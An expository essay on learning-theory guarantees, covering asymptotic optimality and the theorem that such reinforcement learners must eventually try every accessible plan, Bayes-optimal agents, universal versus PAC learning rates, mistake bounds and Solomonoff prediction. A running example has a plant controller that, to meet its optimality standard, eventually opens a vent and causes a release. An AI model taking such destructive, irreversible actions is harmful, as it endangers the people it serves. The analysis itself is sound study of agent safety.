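No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in all computable environments. Leike's example, which goes back to Hutter, has two worlds. In the first, choosing α as the first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and choosing β leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't know which world it is in before it acts. After m steps, its regret is m if it chose α in the first world or β in the second. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in both.

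Researchers have therefore looked for environments in which an agent can recover from early errors. Leike calls an environment recoverable if, for an agent that acts optimally from step t onwards, it matters less and less as t grows whether the agent acted optimally or as badly as possible before then. He proves that in such environments asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than time. Geometric discounting meets these conditions, but it makes recoverability hard to satisfy because its horizon stays the same length. The agent has no more time to repair the damage from a million bad steps than from ten.

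Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, had studied a similar condition for long-run average reward. They imagine two people in the same environment. One makes k possibly bad choices and then learns what the environment is and how to act in it, while the other acts optimally from the start. In a "value-stable" environment, the first person can earn as much as the second from then on, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. For any countable class of such environments, a single policy attains the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. Many environments are value-stable, including every finite environment in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action and some policy keeps returning to every state. But the plant is not value-stable, because after a release the first person earns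 nothing and the second still earns 0.9 a minute.

### Why an optimal agent has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent will be killed or incapacitated if the true environment satisfies what they call the No Heaven assumption. They note that agents built for sublinear regret in ergodic environments were already known to fall into traps when there are any, but asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard.

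Under this assumption, the agent cannot keep getting near-maximal rewards forever in the true environment. Formally, with probability 1, the limit superior of the agent's value V^π(h_t) is below 1, so from some step on the value stays below 1 by some margin. Single rewards of 1 can still occur infinitely often, as long as they do not fill most of the period that matters for the agent's value. The plant that gives a reward of 0.9 a minute satisfies the assumption, because no policy has a value above 0.9 there.

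The central step is the Try Everything lemma. It concerns contexts, which are sets of histories that a program can recognise, such as all histories in which the vent has never been open. If a context occurs infinitely often, then for every computable deterministic plan and every number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for m steps from that context infinitely often.

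To prove this for a plan of one action, suppose, for contradiction, that with positive probability the context keeps recurring but the agent takes the action there only n − 1 times in total. Consider an environment ν that is identical to the true one until the agent takes the action in that context for the nth time, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after that. ν is computable, and so belongs to the class, because a program can compute the true environment and the plan and can recognise the context.

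On the runs in question, the agent never takes the action an nth time, so it receives exactly the same percepts in ν as in the true environment. In ν, however, the agent is one action away from maximal reward forever whenever the context recurs, so the optimal value at that point is 1. On these runs, the probability that the agent will still take the action an nth time tends to zero, so its value in ν approaches its value in the true environment, which stays below 1 by a margin under the No Heaven assumption. The agent's value in ν therefore fails, with positive probability, to converge to the optimal value, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. Since n could be any whole number, the agent must take the action infinitely often.

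For longer plans, the proof uses induction on the number of steps. Suppose the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often but the whole plan only finitely often. Then it is infinitely often one action away from completing the plan again. An environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent completes the plan again leads to the same contradiction.

An asymptotically optimal agent has to find out whether an untried action would be much better, even if it thinks this unlikely. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out on something enormous.

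The plant controller, too, will open the vent at some point, with probability 1. If it never did, the context "the vent has never been open" would occur at every step, and by the lemma the controller would have to open it. Opening the vent ruins the real plant, but a policy that does so can still meet the strong standard. A human operator who never touches the vent earns 0.9 every minute, the best possible result in the real plant. The operator's policy fails the standard because, in an imaginary plant where opening the vent raises the reward to 1 forever, its value stays 0.1 below the optimum at every step.

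### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

The lemma leads to a theorem about events in general. An event is any condition on the agent's whole infinite run, such as "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if there is a recognisable context that occurs infinitely often and a computable plan that, when followed for k steps from that context, causes the event with probability at least ε, where k and ε > 0 are fixed. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

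By their Theorem 1, if the No Heaven assumption holds and an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for every event, with probability 1, the event happens or becomes inaccessible. This is because the agent follows the relevant plan infinitely often if the event stays accessible. Infinitely many of these attempts don't overlap, and each of those multiplies the probability that the event has not yet happened by at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, that probability is at most about 37% after 1,000 non-overlapping attempts and 0.0045% after 10,000, and it goes to zero in the limit.

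Theorem 2 applies to weakly asymptotically optimal agents. These agents may neglect contexts that take up a vanishing share of their time, so the theorem covers only contexts that occur "regularly", meaning that the fraction of steps at which they occur does not tend to zero. With probability 1, each event happens or stops being regularly accessible. A valve that the agent can reach only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on falls under Theorem 1 but not Theorem 2. The plant's vent is available every minute, so weak asymptotic optimality also leads to a release.

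Neither theorem specifies when the event happens, because the restart construction works whether the policy followed before the switch to Inq is good or bad. If g is the careful operator's policy and N is a million, the controller runs the plant perfectly until its owners retire it. It is still strongly asymptotically optimal, because Inq would take over at step 1,000,001. The guarantee therefore allows a release in the first million minutes but doesn't require one. The danger in that period depends on the particular agent. Agents designed to work toward optimality from the first step, such as Lattimore and Hutter's coin-tosser, tend to explore early.

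### Disputes over the assumption, the word and the class

The No Heaven assumption matters because the proof of the lemma needs the agent to consider a better reward possible than the best one it can really get. If the plant gave a reward of 1 a minute instead of 0.9, with nothing else changed, a controller could reach a value of 1 by running it normally, and the proof would no longer work. Designers might also decide to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever and build it to recognise this decision. Cohen and colleagues say that the agent could then stop exploring, but that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They also say that their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the assumption, because Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp satisfy the lemma anyway.

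The word "incapacitated" in the paper's title is more open to dispute. It describes an agent that no longer has any way to reach destruction. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. They defend it for advanced agents in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, which could not lose every route to destruction without losing much of their ordinary capacity. They point out that psychiatric hospitals know even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

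This reading is plausible for destruction in general, but the theorem does not establish it. For a specific disaster, inaccessibility may be what an engineer wants. If a technician welds the vent shut, a release becomes inaccessible and the plant runs as well as before, except in emergencies that require the vent. An event can also count as inaccessible while it is still possible. If the operators strengthened the vent after each attempt, so that the chance of a release halved every time, that chance would eventually fall below any fixed ε.

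Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. Readers can take it to mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. The theorem holds for any definition because it covers every event, including harmless and welcome ones.

A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, argued that the agent has to explore so much only because it must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter said that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. The author replied that people are only pretty sure the laws won't change, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

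The commenter has identified a premise that the lemma's proof needs, which is that the class contains an environment in which the dangerous act leads to permanent maximal reward. If the designers exclude every environment in which opening the vent is beneficial, the controller no longer has to try it to meet the guarantee. But then the guarantee holds only if they were right about the vent, and they would have to make a similar judgement about every other dangerous act, including those nobody has thought of. The author thinks an agent should not explore at all and should leave exploration to a person or another trusted entity. Mentee, an agent in the same paper, is based on this idea and defers to a mentor.

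### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Another commenter asked why the lesson was not simply to replace asymptotic optimality with Bayes optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent gives each environment a prior probability and chooses the policy with the highest expected value, so it explores only when doing so raises expected value. The best-known example, Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, does this over all computable environments. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI can permanently stop exploring, which he called the "good enough effect".

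Cohen and colleagues work through a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards, or it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, …, so its probability that action 1 gives 1 from step 0 is 1/4.

An agent that never tries action 1 has an expected value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 at step 0, keeps to it if it pays, and otherwise returns to action 0 for good. With probability 1/4 its value is 1. With probability 3/4 it loses the first reward and then gets 1/2 at each step, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

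0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

Never exploring is therefore not Bayes-optimal, and the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore at some point.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every i up to 100 and raises the probability of "forever" to 102/103. One more attempt at any later step then has an expected value of at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

even on the generous assumption that the agent gets the full value of 1 whenever action 1 eventually pays. Staying with action 0 is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If the true i is 150, it earns 1/2 a step forever when it could have earned 1, and the gap never closes.

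Cohen and colleagues think AIXI can reasonably decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, given what their theorems imply for agents that never stop exploring. But Bayes optimality does not guarantee good early behavior either, because it depends on the prior. Leike shows that a suitable prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose rewards stay bounded away from zero. Such a "dogmatic" prior heavily weights environments where any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. In one of his examples, AIXI predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

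In the plant, a prior on which opening the vent leads to permanent zero reward would keep the controller safe from the first minute. If the prior instead gave almost all its weight to the belief that only opening the vent in the first minute prevents permanent zero reward, the controller would open it at once. Both controllers are Bayes-optimal for their own priors. The forum post's author made a similar point in reply to the commenter, saying that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior over all computable environments.

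Leike nevertheless concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only objective and non-trivial standard for general reinforcement learning. Sublinear regret is unattainable, Bayes optimality depends on the prior, and every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For narrower classes of environments there are stronger guarantees, such as bounds on the number of errors that certain optimistic agents make.

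Leike also warns that asymptotic optimality should be taken with "a grain of salt". It gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them, because any of them might hide a treasure. He writes that the agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. The theorems of 2020 make this more precise by adding the No Heaven assumption and the possibility that the trap becomes inaccessible. Leike would prefer guarantees about finite periods, such as exact regret bounds or PAC rates, but no such guarantee can cover all computable environments without further assumptions. He leaves open what a good standard for such agents would be.

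## Learning curves with and without a uniform rate

Guarantees for finite periods exist for problems much narrower than acting in an arbitrary computable environment. The best-studied of these problems is classification from random examples, where the learner is a passive predictor and every example comes from the same source. Even here, theorists work with two kinds of rate. One lets a user calculate in advance how much data is enough, while the other can hold for a learner that does hardly better than chance after a million examples.

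### Constants that may or may not depend on the source

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a point, such as a sensor reading, and y is its label, 0 or 1. The learner receives n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution P and outputs a classifier, a rule that gives every point a label. The classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from P, and the learning curve is the expected error as a function of n.

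The designer's assumptions are expressed as a concept class, which is a set of classifiers. In the simplest setting, called realizable, the class contains classifiers whose error under P is zero or as close to zero as one likes. The size of a class matters less than its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, threshold classifiers assign 1 to numbers that are at least t and 0 to all others. Their VC dimension is 1, because no threshold assigns 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

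PAC theory looks for a bound that holds for every realizable P at once. For a class of VC dimension d, the best learner's worst-case expected error after n examples is

min(d/n, 1), up to a constant factor,

and the constant is the same for all distributions. If d is infinite, the worst-case error stays above some fixed positive number however large n is.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, study a weaker promise. A class is universally learnable at rate R if there is a learner such that, for every realizable P, there are constants C, c > 0 with

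expected error after n examples ≤ C · R(cn) for all n.

Here C and c may depend on P. Bousquet and colleagues argue that PAC theory is too pessimistic to explain practice, because it lets the worst distribution change with n. Someone who trains a classifier has one data source and sees one curve. In experiments from the early 1990s, some real curves fell much faster than PAC theory predicts. Every individual curve can even fall exponentially while the highest of them at each n falls only like 1/n.

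This is a good argument for using universal rates to explain a learning curve that has already been measured. It does not help a user who needs a guarantee before collecting data, because C and c depend on P, which the user doesn't know. Like any bound with an unspecified constant, a universal rate also still holds when a prefix is replaced, because a larger C can cover the first N examples.

### Convergence as slow as one likes

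A learner is universally consistent if, for every distribution, its expected error converges to the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that such learners exist. *Slow Rates of Convergence* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) shows that none of them can have a convergence rate that holds for all distributions.

They begin with a fixed number of examples n. Take K equally likely points and label each by a fair coin toss. A fresh point is missing from the data with probability (1 − 1/K)^n, and the learner can then only guess its label. Averaged over all labellings, the expected error is therefore at least

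½ · (1 − 1/K)^n,

and some labelling is at least as bad as the average. As K grows this tends to ½, although a perfect classifier exists for each labelling. So no learner can promise an error below 25% after 10^8 examples, even if the user knows that the labels contain no noise.

In this argument the bad distribution depends on n, but a stronger theorem gives a single bad distribution for all n. The theorem applies to any sequence a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ … that starts at 1/16 or below and tends to zero, however slowly. For every learner there is a distribution, again with a perfect classifier, on which the learner's expected error is at least a_n at every n.

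The construction uses infinitely many points with probabilities p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ …, each labelled by a coin toss. After n examples the learner has seen at most n different points, so the unseen points have total probability at least p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …. Devroye and colleagues choose the probabilities so that this sum is always at least 8a_n. They also keep each unseen point so improbable, relative to the sum, that a lucky guess barely reduces the error. The probability that the learner's error falls below 2a_n is then at most e^(−2n). Over all n, these probabilities sum to less than 0.16, so at least one labelling keeps the expected error at or above a_n for every n.

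The sequence can stay at 1/16 for its first trillion terms, so every universally consistent learner has a noiseless distribution on which its expected error is still at least 1/16 after a trillion examples, even though the error converges to zero.

### Exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

That theorem allows every possible labelling. Convergence can be faster with a smaller concept class. Bousquet and colleagues found that, for any class of at least three classifiers (subject to a mild technical condition), the best universal rate is either exponential (e^(−n)) or linear (1/n), or else convergence can be arbitrarily slow. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends this result to any fixed number of labels.

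The outcome depends on a game in which an examiner names a point, waits for the learner to predict its label, and declares the prediction wrong. The examiner may do this only as long as some classifier in the class agrees with all the examiner's answers so far. An infinite Littlestone tree is a plan that lets the examiner go on forever, whatever the learner predicts. If no plan guarantees the examiner more than d rounds, some learner makes at most d mistakes in total. An infinite VCL tree is a plan for a version that is harder for the examiner, who names k points in round k, and every one of their 2^k labellings must still be possible.

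- Without an infinite Littlestone tree, the best rate is exponential.
- With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, it is linear.
- With an infinite VCL tree, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

Thresholds show the difference between the first two cases. On the real line, the examiner can keep naming the midpoint of the interval in which the threshold may still lie, so the game never ends and the rate is linear. If thresholds and points are whole numbers, a learner can answer 0 until it is told that some number, say 1,000, has the label 1. Only finitely many thresholds then remain, so the game must end and the rate is exponential. But nobody can say in advance how long the game will last, because that first number can be arbitrarily large.

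### An exponential rate and a million bad examples

One of Bousquet and colleagues' examples, with numbers put in, shows how little an exponential rate implies about a prefix. The points lie in separate blocks, with one block of k points for each whole number k. A classifier in the class may label the points of a single block in any way, and it labels every point outside that block 0. The VC dimension is infinite because the blocks have no maximum size, so PAC theory gives no uniform rate.

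A simple learner nevertheless has an exponential universal rate. It predicts 1 for every point it has seen with the label 1, and 0 for all others. It errs only on unseen points whose true label is 1, all of which lie in one finite block. If p is the smallest positive probability of any point with true label 1, the expected error after n examples is at most (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn), so the exponential rate holds with C = 1 and c = p.

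Now suppose the true block has k = 10^9 points and P draws them uniformly. By the coin-toss calculation, the expected error after a million examples, averaged over all labellings of the block, is at least

½ · (1 − 10^(−9))^1,000,000 ≈ 0.4995.

This is true of every learner, however clever, so each has some labelling that leaves it at 49.95% or worse. For the simple learner, any labelling with equal numbers of 0s and 1s will do, and its whole curve is then easy to calculate:

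| Examples | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 49.95% |
| 1 billion | 18.4% |
| 3.9 billion | about 1% |
| 10 billion | 0.002% |

The error falls exponentially, but it halves only once every 693 million examples. A controller that makes a million decisions in its lifetime would end with a classifier about as accurate as a coin flip. A larger block makes this initial period of high error longer, and the class contains blocks of every size.

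The general method that Bousquet and colleagues use to prove exponential rates has the same weakness. They start from a learner that wins the examiner's game, and so makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence. On random data, the time of its last mistake is random too. Let t* be a number of examples after which this learner has zero error with probability at least 7/8. The method trains separate copies on batches of data and takes a majority vote. Since t* depends on the unknown P, it estimates a suitable batch size by testing the copies on the other half of the data. One term in the resulting bound on the probability of a non-zero error is

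t* · e^(−⌊n/2t*⌋/128),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Even if t* is only 1,000, this term stays above 1, and the bound is empty, until n reaches 1,770,000. The method may well do better than its bound, but the theorem does not promise that.

### Standard training methods and noisy data

Most practical methods resemble empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses a classifier from the class that makes the fewest errors on the data. Several classifiers often tie, and the theory assumes the worst choice among them. In PAC theory, this worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor. Universal rates can worsen far more, as Hanneke and Xu (2024) showed for the realizable setting in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*. They found that the only possible rates for classes ERM can learn at all are e^(−n), 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. ERM's rate is exponential only for finite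 classes, and it can be arbitrarily slow whenever the VC dimension is infinite.

Suppose, for example, that the points are whole numbers and every label is 0. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 never errs. ERM has to output a threshold, which may be just above the largest number seen so far, so it errs whenever a larger number turns up, and its rate is only 1/n.

ERM can do worse in a variant of the block class where the blocks have 2, 4, 8, … points and each classifier assigns the label 1 to at least half the points in one block. If every true label is 0 and the sample contains fewer than half the points in some block, ERM can choose a classifier that labels the block's unseen points 1. This classifier fits the sample perfectly but is wrong on at least half the block.

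| Class | Uniform rate | Best universal rate | Worst ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1/n | exponential | 1/n |
| Exactly one whole number labelled 1 | 1/n | exponential | log(n)/n |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| At least half of one block labelled 1 | none | exponential | arbitrarily slow |
| All classifiers on whole numbers | none | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

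*The uniform rates are those of the best learner.*

More recent work drops the assumption that the class contains a (nearly) perfect classifier and studies the excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best classifier in the class. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that ERM's excess error falls exponentially for finite classes, faster than 1/√n for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slowly for classes of infinite VC dimension.

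*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) gives a complete characterization of the best achievable rates, using the same two kinds of tree. Finite classes still have an exponential rate. An infinite class without an infinite Littlestone tree has a near-exponential rate, e^(−o(n)), where the exponent may grow like n/log n or any other function that grows more slowly than n. If a class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the excess falls faster than 1/√n on every distribution, but no single faster rate holds for all of them, so the rate itself, as well as its constants, may depend on P. The theorem also covers noiseless distributions, so the billion-point block is a bad prefix for these learners too.

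A finer analysis separates the part of a bound that depends on the distribution from the part that doesn't. The bound in a theorem from *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) has a leading term proportional to 1/n, whose constant depends only on the class and on how far the theorem relaxes the agnostic standard, and a remainder, C·e^(−cn), that may depend on how the points are distributed. The remainder becomes negligible in the limit, but it may stay large until n is enormous, as e^(−n/1,000,000,000) did in the block example, where it kept the error near one half.

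### What a user can calculate in advance

To get a uniform rate, the designer has to rule something out. Suppose that at most ten points, wherever they are, have the label 1. The classifiers that satisfy this have VC dimension 10, since none of them labels eleven points 1. The simple learner from the block example still errs only on unseen points labelled 1. Such a point, if its probability is p, adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected error, and this never exceeds 1/(e·n), whatever p is. Therefore

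expected error after n examples ≤ 10/(e·n) ≈ 3.68/n.

The bound falls below 0.1% at 3,679 examples and is about 0.0004% at a million. The same reasoning gives a PAC statement. After a million examples, the error can exceed 0.02% only if one of the ten points has a probability above 0.002% and is missing from those examples. The chance of that is at most 10 · (1 − 0.00002)^1,000,000, or about two in a hundred million.

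This is the same learner under a different assumption. If m points have the label 1, the bound becomes m/(e·n). For the billion-point block with half its labels equal to 1, the bound is 184 after a million examples, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The designer also has to fix the class before seeing the data. A million draws from the billion-point block include just under 500,000 different points labelled 1. If the designer then assumed that there were no more than 500,000 such points in total, they would calculate an expected error of at most 18%, but the true figure is almost 50%.

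Even if the truth lies outside the class, a uniform bound can limit how far the chosen classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest in the class. Suppose someone tests 1,000 classifiers on a million examples and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The probability is at most one in a million that its error rate exceeds the lowest among the 1,000 by more than 0.66 percentage points. But if that lowest rate is 30%, the bound still holds when the chosen classifier is wrong 30% of the time.

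A user who distrusts the class can instead measure a classifier's error on fresh examples. With 10,000 of them, the share of mistakes has at least a 99.93% chance of being within two percentage points of the true error, whatever the distribution or class. This test would reveal that the classifier in the block example is nearly useless before anyone connected it to a vent. The test requires labelled examples that nobody has to act on, and it measures the error of the current classifier, not of later ones.

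Even a valid uniform bound on expected error does not show when errors occur or which kind they are. Suppose the grid fails whenever the load reaches an unknown threshold, and the plant controller predicts a cut at any load above the highest one the grid has carried without failing. It gives a false alarm only when a safe load sets a new record. If loads are independent draws from one distribution, the latest of n + 1 loads is the highest safe one with probability at most 1/(n + 1), which gives a uniform bound on the expected error. The controller therefore gives at most 14.4 false alarms on average in a million minutes. But up to 5.2 of them come in the first hundred minutes, and in the first minute, with no record yet, the controller predicts a cut at any load and opens the vent. A controller that predicts cuts only at or above the lowest load that has already caused one has the same bound,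 but all its errors are missed cuts.

The bound also assumes that the draws are independent. If the load rises a little every minute, as it might on a winter afternoon, each minute's load is a new record and causes another false alarm. A better learner could handle that pattern, but an adversary who chooses the loads can make any learner err in every round. This follows from Bousquet and colleagues' theorem on the examiner's game, because thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree.

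## Mistake bounds, which count errors without dating them

An adversary who chooses the loads on the grid can make any learner err every minute if the threshold at which the grid fails can be any real number. With a meter of finite resolution, the number of errors can be bounded. If the meter distinguishes 2^20 − 1 load levels, and the grid either fails whenever the load reaches one unknown level or never fails, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 hypotheses. A simple learner then makes at most 20 mistakes, whatever loads the adversary chooses and however long the run lasts. This limit on the total number of errors is called a mistake bound. It does not require independent data, but it does not limit when the errors occur.

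### Halving the list of hypotheses

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes learning as a series of trials. In each trial the learner sees an instance, such as a load, predicts 0 or 1, and then finds out whether it was right. A single target function determines all the correct answers, and the learner knows a class of functions that contains it.

The halving algorithm keeps a list of the functions in the class that agree with every answer so far, and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, the algorithm removes at least half the list. After 20 mistakes, a list of 2^20 functions has shrunk to one. The target never leaves the list, so the last function is the target and a 21st mistake is impossible. For a class C, the same argument gives at most log₂|C| mistakes.

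This guarantee does constrain a finite initial run of forecasts. A forecaster that halves a list of 2^20 hypotheses makes at most 20 mistakes, so it gets at least 999,980 of the controller's million forecasts right. Replacing its first 21 forecasts with wrong ones would break this guarantee, but not one that promised only finitely many mistakes without giving a number.

The cap can be loose. In Littlestone's example, each function in the class has the value 1 at exactly one instance. The majority predicts 0 until the single 1 appears, which rules out every function but one, so the algorithm makes at most one mistake even if the class has 2^20 members.

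### The Littlestone dimension

The exact cap on mistakes comes from the game in which an examiner names points and declares each prediction wrong. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of rounds for which the examiner can be sure of doing this while keeping its answers consistent with some member of the class. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) traces the name to a 2009 paper, published two decades after Littlestone's own.

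If the Littlestone dimension is d, the examiner can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than d. It splits the remaining functions by their value at the new instance and predicts the value whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining functions by at least 1. If it didn't, both groups would have the same dimension as the set before the split, and the examiner could force one more mistake than that dimension allows by starting with this instance.

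Lecture notes by Sutherland and Hu (2025), *Online Learning*, show that the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and, for a finite class, at most log₂ of the class's size. The 2^20 grid hypotheses have Littlestone dimension 20 but VC dimension 1. For thresholds on all the whole numbers, a good learner always brings the game to an end, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite because the examiner can win any number of rounds d announced in advance by using 2^d of the thresholds.

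A learner can at most halve its mistake bound by randomising its predictions. If the examiner picks each answer by tossing a coin, every prediction is wrong with probability 1/2, so any learner makes at least d/2 mistakes on average, or 10 for the grid. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) shows that the exact optimum for randomised learners is a probabilistic variant of the same dimension.

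A learner that achieves the optimal mistake bound may not be computable. *On Computable Online Learning* (2023) recounts an example with one function for each computer program e. The function is 1 at 2e, also 1 at 2e + 1 if e halts when run on its own code, and 0 everywhere else. The class has Littlestone dimension 1, so an optimal learner can make at most one mistake. It has to predict 0 at 2e, since a wrong 1 would use up that mistake while almost the whole class was still possible. If the correct value is 1, the learner must then predict the value at 2e + 1 correctly, which requires knowing whether e halts. No program can determine this for every e. A program that simply guesses 0 at 2e + 1 makes at most two mistakes, one more than the optimal bound.

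### A permitted mistake in the last minute

Littlestone points out that we cannot say how early the mistakes will come, because the adversary controls the order of the instances. The adversary could repeat a single instance for as long as it likes, then present others that the learner cannot yet answer.

Suppose the plant's engineers know that the grid can carry 500 megawatts, and the 2^20 hypotheses differ only about what happens above that. For 999,999 minutes the load stays below 500. All the hypotheses correctly forecast "no cut" each time, so the controller eliminates none of them. In the last minute before the owners retire the controller, the load jumps to just above the middle of the disputed range. Slightly more than half of the hypotheses forecast a cut, so the controller opens the vent, but no cut comes. This is the controller's only mistake, which is within the 20 its guarantee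 allows.

An observer could have foreseen this risk from the length of the controller's list, but not from its perfect record. When N hypotheses remain, the halving algorithm can make at most log₂ N more mistakes, and after 999,999 minutes without a mistake that bound was still 20. An adversary could also have forced all 20 mistakes in the first 20 minutes by always choosing a load near the middle of the range still in dispute.

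We can set a deadline for learning if the loads are independent draws and the controller can practise with the vent disconnected. If the controller changes its hypothesis only after a mistake, which Littlestone notes doesn't affect the cap, it holds at most 21 hypotheses in turn. Practice ends when one of them has gone 15,000 draws without a mistake, which takes at most 21 × 15,000 = 315,000 draws. A hypothesis that errs more than 0.1% of the time lasts that long with probability below e^(−15), so the chance of ending up with such a hypothesis is under one in 100,000. This is a PAC guarantee with a deadline, but it requires that errors do no harm before the deadline.

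### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff's idealised predictor applies the same idea to every computable source of bits at once. Like the agent Inq, it starts with more weight on sources with shorter programs and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A source μ starts with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. The predictor forecasts the next bit with the weighted average of the sources' probabilities.

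If the true source involves no chance, the mistake count works much as it does for halving. The probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit that came, and this is at least the true source's weight, 2^(−K). Each time the predictor predicts the wrong bit, it gives the right one a probability of 1/2 or less. K + 1 such errors would push the product below 2^(−K), so the predictor makes at most K.

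When chance is involved, even a forecaster who knows the source will guess some bits wrongly, so the bound measures the gap between the predictor's probability and the true one. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result in the form

Σ_{t=1}^{∞} E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] < ½ · ln 2 · K(μ),

where ξ_t is the predictor's probability that bit t is 1 and μ_t is the true probability. For K = 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 347. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has a bound twice as large, because it adds up the squared gaps for both values of the bit.

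A total squared error of 347 allows 1,386 forecasts that are off by 0.5, or 34,700 that are off by 0.1. These figures are expectations, but Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reports a sharper bound that also limits single runs. For K = 1,000, there is less than a one in 20,000 chance that more than about 71,300 forecasts in the whole infinite run are off by more than 0.1. Those errors could be the first 71,300 forecasts or come at any later time. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, acknowledge that because the predictor is universal, nothing useful can be said about how well it predicts at a particular step.

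All these figures leave out an additive constant, which depends on the programming language that defines K. Hutter treats such constants as reasonable in size, which for him includes 100 and perhaps even 2^30. The latter is more than a thousand times the number of decisions the controller will ever make.

### Why no single number covers every source

The bound is finite for each computable source because some finite program computes that source. But only finitely many programs fit within any given number of bits, so K has no upper limit over the infinite class of computable sources.

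The predictor can be wrong for the controller's entire life. In one sequence, each of the first million bits is the opposite of the one the predictor favours at that step, and every later bit is 0. A program that stores the million bits in a table can produce this sequence, so the sequence is in the class. The mistake cap still holds, which means any such sequence has a K of at least about a million. A cleverer predictor could not avoid this in general, because, as Hutter notes, errors in proportion to K are unavoidable for most sources.

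Anyone who knew K for the real source could at least work out the cap, but no program can compute K. If one could, then a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, could go through all strings of bits in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose K exceeds a million. This is a contradiction, because printing that string should take a program of more than a million bits.

One can approach K from above. Every program found to produce the right output gives an upper limit on K, but a shorter program that is still running may yet produce it too. So in practice the engineers have to assume a limit on K. If they assume that some program of at most 1,000 bits generates the grid's cuts exactly, the class has fewer than 2^1001 members, and halving would also make at most 1,000 mistakes.

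Past data can lower the bound on future errors. Chernov and colleagues prove that the expected future error depends mainly on how many more bits it takes to describe the source once the data so far are known. In their example, the same random picture of 512 by 512 pixels arrives repeatedly. The original bound is of the order of the picture's complexity, about 6.3 million bits, but after the first picture the new bound is a small constant. The remaining complexity plays the same role as the remaining length of the halving algorithm's list, except that nobody can compute it.

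### Regret, PAC and Uniform-PAC

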